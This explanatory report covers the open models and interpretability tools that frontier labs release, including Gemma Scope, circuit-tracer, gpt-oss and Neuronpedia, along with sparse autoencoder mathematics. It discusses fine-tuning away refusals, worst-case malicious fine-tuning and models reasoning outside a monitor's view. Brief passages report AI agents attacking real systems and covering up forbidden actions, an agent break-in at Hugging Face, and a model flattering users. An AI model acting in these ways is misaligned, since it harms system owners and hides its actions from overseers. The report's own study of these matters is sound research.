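# Open Models and Interpretability Tools That Frontier AI Labs Release for Outside Research

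## What do frontier labs give outside researchers, and what do they keep?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models mostly sell access to them and keep the models private. A customer sends text over the internet and gets text back. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models in November 2026, and outsiders can't download any of them, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the vendors' announcements.

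The same companies also publish research releases, which are models, tools or datasets for others to study while the labs' frontier models stay private. Google DeepMind offers a family of small language models, Gemma, and a large set of tools for looking inside them. Anthropic has released software for tracing how a model arrives at an answer, and OpenAI released two downloadable models under the name gpt-oss in August 2025. Much of the safety research outside the labs depends on such releases. How well they substitute for frontier models depends on which parts of a model a researcher needs to see.

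### Weights, activations and the training record

A language model is a very long calculation. Training sets the numbers used in it, called weights or parameters, which then stay fixed. Anyone who has the file of weights has the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion parameters, in a file of about 61 gibibytes.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers, and the list passed from one to the next is 2,880 numbers long. Activations change with every prompt, unlike the model's weights, so a researcher studying what happened during a particular answer looks at the activations. But nobody can read them directly. Google DeepMind's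 *Gemma Scope* (2024) explains that researchers once hoped each number would correspond to one concept, but that in practice a single number responds to many unrelated ones. Most interpretability tools, which are tools for working out what goes on inside a model, exist because of this problem.

Labs also keep the training record, which consists of the training data (the text the model learned from), checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training), and the training code and settings. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million GPU-hours, or about 240 years on a single chip, and the published file shows only the end result.

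### Four levels of access

Much of the usual vocabulary for describing access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Black-box access means sending queries and observing outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, which measure how the output would shift if an internal number changed. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, such as documentation, training data, code and the developer's own test results. These terms suit an auditor who negotiates with a lab, but four levels matter more for a researcher who works only with what is public.

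The lowest level of access is ordinary use, through a chat window or an API (an interface that lets programs send requests to the model). This lets anyone test whether a user can talk the model into helping with something its developer trained it to refuse. One success shows that it's possible, but failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it isn't. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the filters around a commercial product can hide what the underlying model is able to do, and that limits on the number of requests may leave a tester with too few samples for statistics.

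Some developers also sell fine-tuning through an API. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a copy of the model on them and hosts it without releasing the weights. Researchers can use this to measure how little extra training it takes to undo a model's refusals, which they couldn't learn from prompting alone. Specialists disagree about how to classify this kind of access. Charnock and colleagues count the ability to fine-tune as white-box access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of AI companies, lists it as outside-the-box access. When the developer hosts the model, the customer sees the altered model's outputs but not its internals.

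Researchers can do much more with downloadable weights. They can record every activation, overwrite some of them and run the model again to see what changes. They don't need anyone's approval, and others can repeat the experiment on exactly the same model five years later. They can also investigate whether the reasoning a model writes down matches the computation that produced its answer, which they couldn't do with the text alone. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) lists such discrepancies among the things its tools should help people study.

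The most open releases include the training data and checkpoints along with the weights. With these, a researcher can investigate where a bad behaviour came from by searching the data for passages that might have taught it and testing successive checkpoints to see when it first appeared. With enough money, they could retrain the model without the suspect passages. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after something has gone wrong, places tracing behaviour to training data at the fullest level of access, and describes the typical investigator at that level as the model's owner.

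### Open-weight and fully open

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, but usually not its training data. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and usually intermediate checkpoints. Many people call any downloadable model "open source", which blurs the difference between these top two levels.

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who has built fully open models, classes Meta's Llama and the Chinese families Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as open-weight. Its fully open examples come from other kinds of organisation: Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM from Hugging Face, the site where most people download models. Lambert's example of a case in between is Nvidia's Nemotron, which comes with a good part of its data. The developer and blogger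 Simon Willison singled out Olmo 3, from late 2025, because it came with its full data, training process and checkpoints.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the definition of open source AI set by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body. None came with the information about training data that the definition requires. Gemma and gpt-oss are also open-weight models, so a researcher who wants to trace a behaviour to its source in the training data has to use a fully open model from outside the frontier labs.

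### The main releases

In an early example from June 2024, OpenAI published sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, a 2019 model whose weights were already public. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. OpenAI did not release the far larger one it had trained on GPT-4.

Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope release followed within weeks and was much bigger. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 sparse autoencoders, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and a few layers of a third. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to all five sizes of Gemma 3. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a library that draws attribution graphs. These diagrams show which internal features influenced which others as a model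 produced a single answer. Labs have also published "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that others can practise finding it.

| Release | Date | Size | Licence | What the lab withheld | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope | July 2024 (tools) | 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters | Tools CC-BY-4.0; models on Google's own terms | Gemma's training data; Gemini weights | Lieberum and colleagues |
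| Gemma 3 with Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 (tools) | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Tools CC-BY-4.0; models on Google's own terms | Gemma's training data; Gemini weights | McDougall and colleagues |
| circuit-tracer | May 2025 | Software; first examples on models of 1 and 2 billion parameters | Open source; the announcement names no licence | Claude's weights and the tools trained on Claude | Anthropic |
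| gpt-oss | August 2025 | 20.9 and 116.8 billion parameters | Apache 2.0, with a usage policy | Training data; versions fine-tuned to test for misuse | OpenAI |
| Lab-made test models | Various | Varies with the model that the lab modified | Varies | The lab's frontier weights | |

The licences differ, though they matter less to most researchers than the last column. CC-BY-4.0 and Apache 2.0 let people use, alter and redistribute the material, even commercially, if they keep the credits and notices. The Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models come with conditions, and Lambert notes that Google's terms let the company restrict use remotely. The tools for studying these models therefore have fewer restrictions than the models themselves. Google moved to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4.

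### Neuronpedia

Several of these releases are available to the public through one website, Neuronpedia. Its *Introduction* describes an open-source platform with a database of material from inside models and free tools that need no setup or GPU. The site now offers more than five terabytes of this material. A visitor can look up a feature, read the passages of text on which it is most active, type in new text to test it, or strengthen it and see how the model's answers change.

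Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, built around safety-relevant features in the largest Gemma 3 chat model. It also provides the interface where people draw and share attribution graphs for Anthropic's library. Neither company owns the site. A small organisation called Decode Research built and operates it, with Johnny Lin as the main contributor. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of the site's code and four terabytes of datasets. The site is probably the most useful item in the collection for a student with a laptop, because it removes the need to run anything, but it only covers models that someone has uploaded.

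### Five parts of the gap

The gap between safety research inside and outside the labs is better treated as five separate gaps: in the models studied, the tools, the compute, the training records, and the data on real use. A release can close one and leave the others unchanged.

Outside researchers have access to models whose general ability is fairly close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved, and on 3 December 2026 it put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, 93 days behind. But the labs' ready-made interpretability tools are for much smaller and older models, the largest being Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. Labs that release strong open-weight models also tend to keep better models closed. *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition*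 (Anews, 2026) reports that Meta launched the open-weight Muse Spark Open three days after it unveiled two new closed models.

Benchmark scores may not be the right measure. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. This ability matters for safety because it leaves less for a human monitor to read, and a small model from 2025 may have too little of it to study.

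An interpretability tool trained on one model can't simply be reused on the next, so each new model needs its own tools. In August 2026, Google's *Gemma Scope* page offered suites for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 but none for Gemma 4. The sparse autoencoders for Gemma 4 on Neuronpedia date from June 2026 and are listed under the name of one researcher, David Chanin. Outside researchers can evidently fill such gaps themselves, at least in part.

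How many of the gaps outside researchers can fill depends on how much compute they have. Google DeepMind used about 15% as much compute for the first Gemma Scope as it had for training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Gemma Scope 2 took about 110 petabytes of storage. Lieberum and colleagues say a main reason for publishing the first suite was that research outside industry can't go far if every group has to train its own. Researchers can now download the finished tools, but they would have to train a new suite to get the same coverage of a different model.

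Labs share the least about training. OpenAI describes the data behind gpt-oss as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, which it filtered for hazardous material, especially on biosecurity. This gives researchers a rough idea of the data but doesn't let them check whether a particular text was included. Even evaluators whom labs invite in have rarely, if ever, received training data or access to model internals, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

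Data on real use means people's conversations with a model, the instructions businesses give it, and the records of what it did when given tools and a task. The developer of a popular model holds enormous quantities of this data, while a researcher running an open-weight model has only the logs of their own experiments. Public collections exist, and Google DeepMind took user prompts from two of them, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, when it adapted Gemma Scope 2 to chat models. Both date from 2023. LMSYS-Chat-1M records people chatting with language models of that time, but volunteers wrote both sides of the OpenAssistant conversations. Lindsey describes a team at Anthropic that now spends much of its effort on incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. To repeat one of those investigations, an outsider would need both the logs and the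 weights of the model involved.

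## Why do labs publish tools and smaller models but not their best weights?

The labs' main stated reason for keeping their best weights private is that they can't take a release back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people have already downloaded its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases and puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million a month at the time.

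Users can also remove a model's safeguards once its weights are released. A closed model usually runs behind filters, and its developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filters and train it to stop refusing requests. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss this way, its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero and it kept its abilities. Most people wouldn't have to do the training themselves. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", the usual word for a model with its refusals removed.

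Supporters of open weights reply that closed models aren't safe by default. Users often get them to break their rules, and Casper and colleagues note that some of the studies that removed safeguards did so through the fine-tuning services of closed models. Safeguards can also block legitimate users. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on frontier models stopped Hugging Face's staff from using them to analyse the attack. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on their own servers, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. These failures are real, but the developer of a closed model can still fix them afterwards.

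### Copying, prices and free research

Labs also have commercial reasons to withhold their best weights. Any company with servers can sell access to an open-weight model, and the Manhattan Institute observes that competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A lab that published its best model would therefore give up most of its margin.

The think tank says the leading labs keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Keeping weights private doesn't prevent this, because an API also provides outputs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot distilled Anthropic's closed Fable model to build Kimi K3. But private weights let a lab limit requests and ban accounts, whereas a rival with the weights could generate as much text as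 it liked. The fear makes less sense for old models. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the best open Chinese models only four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, so their developers would probably gain little from distilling a closed model from two years ago.

Releasing interpretability tools and small models carries much less of this risk. A sparse autoencoder for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model doesn't help anyone build a competitor to Gemini. The lab can also benefit from outsiders' work. When Anthropic released its circuit-tracing library, it said that understanding of models lags far behind their capabilities and that it hoped outsiders would use the tools and improve them. This gives the lab free research, as critics would point out, but it also gives outsiders tools that few of them could afford to build.

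Recruitment is a plausible motive too. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote the library with guidance from the company's researchers, and people who learn to do research with a lab's tools are obvious candidates for its jobs. Companies rarely give recruitment as a reason, so it's hard to say how much it influences the decision.

### How OpenAI tested the worst case for gpt-oss

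Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Anyone can retrain such a model, so its refusal rate is weak evidence of the risk it poses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks, then measured how capable it became. They assumed an attacker who had skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

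OpenAI's team tested gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, also tracks AI self-improvement, but the team thought gpt-oss was too far below the framework's danger level in that area, called High, for extra training to matter. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology benchmarks and scored lower on the rest. The two models scored about the same on average across four other tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Both did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols.

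The fine-tuned gpt-oss model was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but often by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on one benchmark and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on another. On a third, its differences from all three other open models were too small to distinguish from noise. On SecureBio's tests, it led DeepSeek R1 by roughly three to five points. These leads probably overstate the danger that gpt-oss added, because the team didn't fine-tune the other models in the same way.

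In cybersecurity, fine-tuning barely helped. The model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles changed by no more than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated attacks on whole networks, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, using tools poorly and stopping too early. That's a reason not to rely on the result for long, since a later model that was better at long tasks could do much better on these tests without any special training in hacking.

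OpenAI asked METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. By OpenAI's count, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. It added a new test of protocol troubleshooting with material that isn't online, updated an old virology test, tried stronger set-ups for the cyber tests and stated its assumptions about attackers more clearly. One of the three urgent recommendations it turned down was to drop a protocol benchmark that the reviewer considered a poor match for real laboratory work. OpenAI answered that removing it would leave a major gap.

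Outsiders improved OpenAI's fine-tuning study, and SecureBio helped run some of the tests, but nobody outside OpenAI repeated the fine-tuning. OpenAI says it asked for a review of its methods rather than a repeat of the study because the fine-tuning took so many resources. METR (2025) describes a deliberately narrow review, in which a recommendation was in scope only if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

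OpenAI used the findings to answer two questions when deciding whether to release gpt-oss. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to High. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviewed the tests and concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods hadn't done so. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI decided that it wouldn't. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which came out partway through the study, helped support that decision because gpt-oss's scores stood out less against theirs than against DeepSeek R1's alone.

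Wallace and colleagues list several reasons a determined attacker might do better than they did. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they didn't try to restore the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the benchmarks were also harmless stand-ins for the real tasks.

A deeper problem is that every developer can justify a release by comparing it with other open models. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last, none looks dangerous, but open-weight models still reach High. The study raises this problem and says developers should also weigh absolute risk. OpenAI's best system at the time, ChatGPT Agent, would have failed on that measure, because the company had treated it as High in biology in July 2025, weeks before gpt-oss came out.

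### The July 2026 dispute

A year later, some officials in Washington were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia and Palantir. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reports that there were 235 by 2 August and interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open models.

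The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, that defenders need comparably strong models, and that a wide community can find and fix flaws a closed developer might miss. They also warn that a handful of closed models would become single points of failure. On copying, they defend distillation as a normal technique and want targeted legal remedies for its unlawful uses.

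Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI added their names to the letter over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. They could sign without changing that, because the letter doesn't commit signatories to publish anything. Companies on every side have commercial interests. Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, and companies that sell access to closed models would gain from limits on open competitors.

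Anthropic didn't sign the letter, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Three days after the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement of the company's position that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

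The two sides are closer than the missing signature suggests. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years. The letter's best examples come from software, where a defender who finds a flaw can send out a fix almost at once. Both sides could be right about their own field. If so, a single rule for all open-weight models would be a mistake.

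Amodei would let tests before release decide whether a model's weights are published. Those tests would have to be very reliable, because a developer can test a closed model again when someone invents a better attack but can't recall weights it has already published. The gpt-oss study describes its own test results as noisy. Amodei also accepts that testing would work only if it were global and included China. Casper and colleagues suggest staged deployment as a partial remedy, in which a developer first gives limited access and watches for unexpected uses before publishing the weights.

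### Trading antitrust protection for releases

The Manhattan Institute's proposal would give labs a reason to publish more. The leading labs are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models, without being sued for collusion. Under the proposal, a lab that claimed the safe harbour would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

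The think tank's main concern is competition with China. It cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the site between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. It blames this partly on American releases being voluntary one-offs that developers can't plan around. Safety researchers can't plan around them either. If they knew which model was coming and when, they could budget for the tools that each new model needs.

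One objection to the proposal is that there may be no model strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives that is also safe to publish and poses no threat to the lab's intellectual property. Even by the proposal's own account, the range of suitable models is narrow, and as open Chinese models approach the frontier, a model that can beat them must be closer to it too. A lab could also turn down the deal if it valued secrecy more than cooperation with its rivals.

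### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Labs could release more models if they could remove the dangerous knowledge from strong ones. The most reliable known way is to filter the training data so that the model never learns it, but a lab that also wanted to sell the full version would have to train two models. Filtering has also had mixed results. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic cut a model's score on a test of harmful weapons knowledge by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, without hurting its useful skills. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss and found that the model was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

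Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, propose a method called GRAM that needs only one training run. It adds small modules to each MLP layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately. There is one module per dangerous subject, and the layer's output is a simple sum:

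output = core(x) + m₁·module₁(x) + m₂·module₂(x) + …

Here x is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both help to predict the next word. Training always updates the virology module on this text but updates the shared weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The researchers also switch on a random module during some of the general text, so that the core learns to work with or without it. Deleting the virology module after training should leave a model with little knowledge of virology.

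They measure success with a compute ratio. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts text on that subject as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. In a trial on children's stories with a 26-million-parameter model, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, against 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one deleted topic it scored 0.61, against 0.65 for filtering.

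The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four removable subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM roughly matched five separately filtered models using a fifth of the training compute. An existing method meant to erase knowledge after training did much worse, because a little fine-tuning brought most of the knowledge back. GRAM's advantage was clearest when the researchers hid the labels on half of the training data. It scored 0.60 on deleted subjects (lower is better), while filtering scored 0.85 because it let the unlabelled dangerous text through. With full labels, the simpler approach of training on filtered data and then adding each subject back with a small adapter did about as well as GRAM.

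AE Studio (2026) claims in a press release that the released model behaved as if it had never learned the material, even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. But the attackers in the paper had about half a million tokens of text to train on, and the researchers expect an attacker with substantially more text to recover some of the material. OpenAI, by contrast, imagined an attacker with millions of dollars. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as the larger gpt-oss, and the researchers trained it only once. The gap between kept and deleted subjects widened with size relative to an ordinary model of the same size, but Roland and colleagues note that bigger models were still better at the deleted subjects than smaller ones.

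They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and some knowledge may be too entangled to separate. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because a model without the knowledge attackers use might not have been much help to Hugging Face in July. Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

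If GRAM did work at full scale, a lab could sell a complete model to vetted customers and publish the same model without its dangerous modules. Researchers would get a model far closer to the frontier than Gemma 3, although they couldn't use it to study the knowledge the lab had removed. But GRAM only deals with misuse, so rivals could still distil the published model and hosts could still undercut the lab's prices. A lab might therefore keep even a safe version of its best model private.

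## What is Gemma Scope, and how does a sparse autoencoder work?

Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for its Gemma models. The 2024 suite covers Gemma 2, and Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3. Each SAE picks out a short list of patterns in the activations from one place inside a model. Some of these patterns match ideas people recognise, such as idioms or online scams.

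### Why single neurons are hard to read

Interpretability researchers often call one position in an activation a neuron. A single neuron can respond to many unrelated concepts, such as France, semicolons and cricket scores, and researchers call this problem polysemanticity.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual explanation, a hypothesis known as superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than a layer has numbers, so it can't give each concept its own neuron. Instead, it represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across all the layer's numbers. A layer of several thousand numbers has room for only that many directions at exact right angles to each other, but it has room for an enormous number that are almost at right angles. These directions overlap only slightly, so the overlaps do little harm as long as few concepts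 are active at once.

A language model usually draws on only a few of the concepts it has learned at any one time. Lieberum and colleagues give the example of a model that draws on relativity when it answers a question about Einstein, but on eggs and probably not relativity when it writes about omelettes. If each concept has its own direction, an activation should therefore be the sum of a few directions from a very long list. Nobody has that list, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to learn it from examples, along with a rule for deciding which directions are present.

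### From an activation to latents and back

An SAE has two halves. The encoder gives every direction in the list a score:

f(x) = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

Here x is the activation, a list of n numbers. W_enc is a grid of learned numbers with M rows, one for each direction, and M is much larger than n. Multiplying x by a row gives a score for how well the activation matches that row's pattern, and b_enc adds a fixed adjustment to each score.

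The symbol σ stands for a rule that turns most scores into zero. Gemma Scope uses one called JumpReLU:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise

Each direction has its own threshold θ, which training also sets. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged.

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the surviving scores:

x̂ = W_dec · f(x) + b_dec

Each of the M columns of W_dec is a direction of length 1. The decoder multiplies each direction by its score and adds up the results. Because most scores are now zero, the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of only a few directions. The columns make up the SAE's dictionary, and M is its width.

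Lieberum and colleagues call each learned direction a latent. They keep the word "feature" for the concepts the language model itself might use, because it's only a hypothesis that the two match.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation has just three numbers, x = (1, 2, 3), and comes from the word "omelette" in a sentence about Paris. The dictionary has four latents with made-up labels. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, both b terms are zero and every threshold is 1.5, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

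| Latent | Direction | Score | After the threshold | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.2 | 2.2 | (1.32, 1.76, 0) |
| France | (0, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 3.0 | (0, 0, 3) |
| Football | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0 | none |
| Weather | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0 | none |

The score for food is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 2.2. Adding the two contributions gives x̂ = (1.32, 1.76, 3), which is close to the original. It is off by 0.32 in the first position and 0.24 in the second, so the squared error is 0.32² + 0.24² = 0.16.

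Football scores 1.0, even though the sentence has nothing to do with football, because football's direction overlaps with food's. Thresholds remove false positives like this. If football's threshold were low enough to let the score through, the reconstruction would be (2.32, 1.76, 3) and the squared error would rise to 1.8.

A real SAE does the same thing on a much larger scale. One common type in Gemma Scope 2 has 262,144 latents, and about 50 of them (roughly one in 5,000) are active on a typical token.

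People or other models label the latents, since an SAE's training doesn't specify which concepts to find. A researcher collects passages on which a latent is active and looks for what they share. Lieberum and colleagues show a latent that is active on parts of "hot cakes", "knock their socks off" and "hit the nail on the head", and apparently responds to idioms.

Researchers can also test a label by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation and seeing what the model then writes. In an example from Google DeepMind, Gemma normally responds that a language model has no personal preferences, but when a set of pirate features is turned up, it responds that its favourite activity is plundering for treasure.

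### How training sets the numbers

Training starts with random directions and adjusts them, along with the encoder and the thresholds, to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The 2024 suite used this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error from the worked example. The second is the number of active latents, which researchers call L0, multiplied by a penalty λ. With λ = 0.1, the loss in the example is 0.16 + 0.2 = 0.36. Dropping food would reduce the penalty term by 0.1 but raise the squared error to 5, so the SAE keeps it. If λ were 5, the loss would be 10.16 with both latents and 10 with only France, so the SAE would drop food. A higher λ gives shorter lists of active latents and worse reconstructions.

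Training for early SAEs penalized the total size of the scores instead of the number of active latents, which pushed every score lower than it should be. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the highest scores for every token. JumpReLU lets the number vary, which makes sense because some tokens probably carry more information than others. Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU because it had performed slightly better than the alternatives in earlier tests.

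Counting latents would prevent training from setting the thresholds. Training works by measuring how the loss would change if each number moved slightly, but moving a threshold from 1.50 to 1.51 in the worked example changes nothing. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, solves this by using an artificial slope for scores in a small zone around each threshold. Lieberum and colleagues found that too wide a zone biases the slopes, and too narrow a zone makes them so noisy that the thresholds fail to train.

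Gemma Scope 2 replaces the fixed price with a target:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (2 / L\*) · (‖f(x)‖₀ − L\*)²

L\* is the target number of active latents. If L\* is 50, an activation that uses exactly 50 latents incurs no penalty. Using 40 or 60 incurs a penalty of 4λ, and using 100 incurs a penalty of 100λ. With the older loss, the team had to try different penalty strengths and see how many latents were active with each one. With a target, they can aim for about the same number in every layer of every model.

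Google DeepMind added a second penalty for latents that are active too often, because a latent that responds to a large share of all text is usually hard to interpret. It found that a strong version of this penalty could eliminate every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens. A few of the SAEs also received a short extra round of training that compared the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction. This training encourages an SAE to preserve the information the model uses to predict the next word, even if that information makes up a small part of the activation.

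### Splitting, absorption and Matryoshka training

Penalizing every active latent can cause unwanted feature splitting in large dictionaries, where a general latent is replaced by several specific ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a punctuation latent that splits, as the dictionary grows, into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each of these is easy to understand, but no latent represents punctuation in general any more. The paper also cites an earlier finding that when researchers doubled the size of an SAE, only a third of the latents in the larger one represented anything new.

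Feature absorption is harder to notice. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found an SAE latent that responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. A larger SAE had a separate latent for Lily, and its latent for female words no longer responded to that name.

This happens because the loss penalises each active latent. Suppose again that λ is 0.1. Using the general latent and the Lily latent together adds 0.2 to the loss. But if the direction for Lily already includes the pattern for female words, the Lily latent is enough by itself and adds only 0.1. Training therefore favours a general latent that stays inactive on "Lily". This is a serious problem for safety research, because a latent that seemed to detect harmful requests might miss the kinds of request that have latents of their own. A researcher who looked only at passages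 where it was active would never see the requests it missed.

Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, helps preserve general latents. Bussmann and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents to reconstruct each activation five times, using only the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all of them. The loss adds up the five reconstruction errors. If the Lily latent comes late in the order, the smallest group can't use it, so the general latent has to keep responding to Lily.

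They tested the method on one layer of the smallest Gemma 2 model by looking for latents that respond to every word beginning with a particular letter. With about 40 latents active per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE. It represented each letter with one latent on average, while the ordinary SAE used three. But it explained 70% of the variation in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. That seems worthwhile for anyone who wants to use single latents as detectors.

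Gemma Scope 2 uses a version of Matryoshka training, and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the Matryoshka paper, also worked on both Gemma Scope suites. Google DeepMind claims in its launch post that the technique resolves certain flaws in the 2024 suite. But the absorption figures come from separate SAEs on an older model, and the Gemma Scope 2 technical paper lists as an open question whether Matryoshka training fixes feature splitting. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the training reduces these faults substantially but doesn't remove them.

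### What the two suites contain

Both suites have SAEs for three places in a layer: the attention block's output, the MLP's output, and the residual stream. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. An SAE on the residual stream shows what the model has computed so far, while SAEs on the other two show what a single block has just added.

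| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with full coverage | Gemma 2 base models with 2 and 9 billion parameters | Gemma 3 base and chat models with 270 million and 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters |
| Partial coverage | Three layers each of the 27-billion base model and the 9-billion chat model | None |
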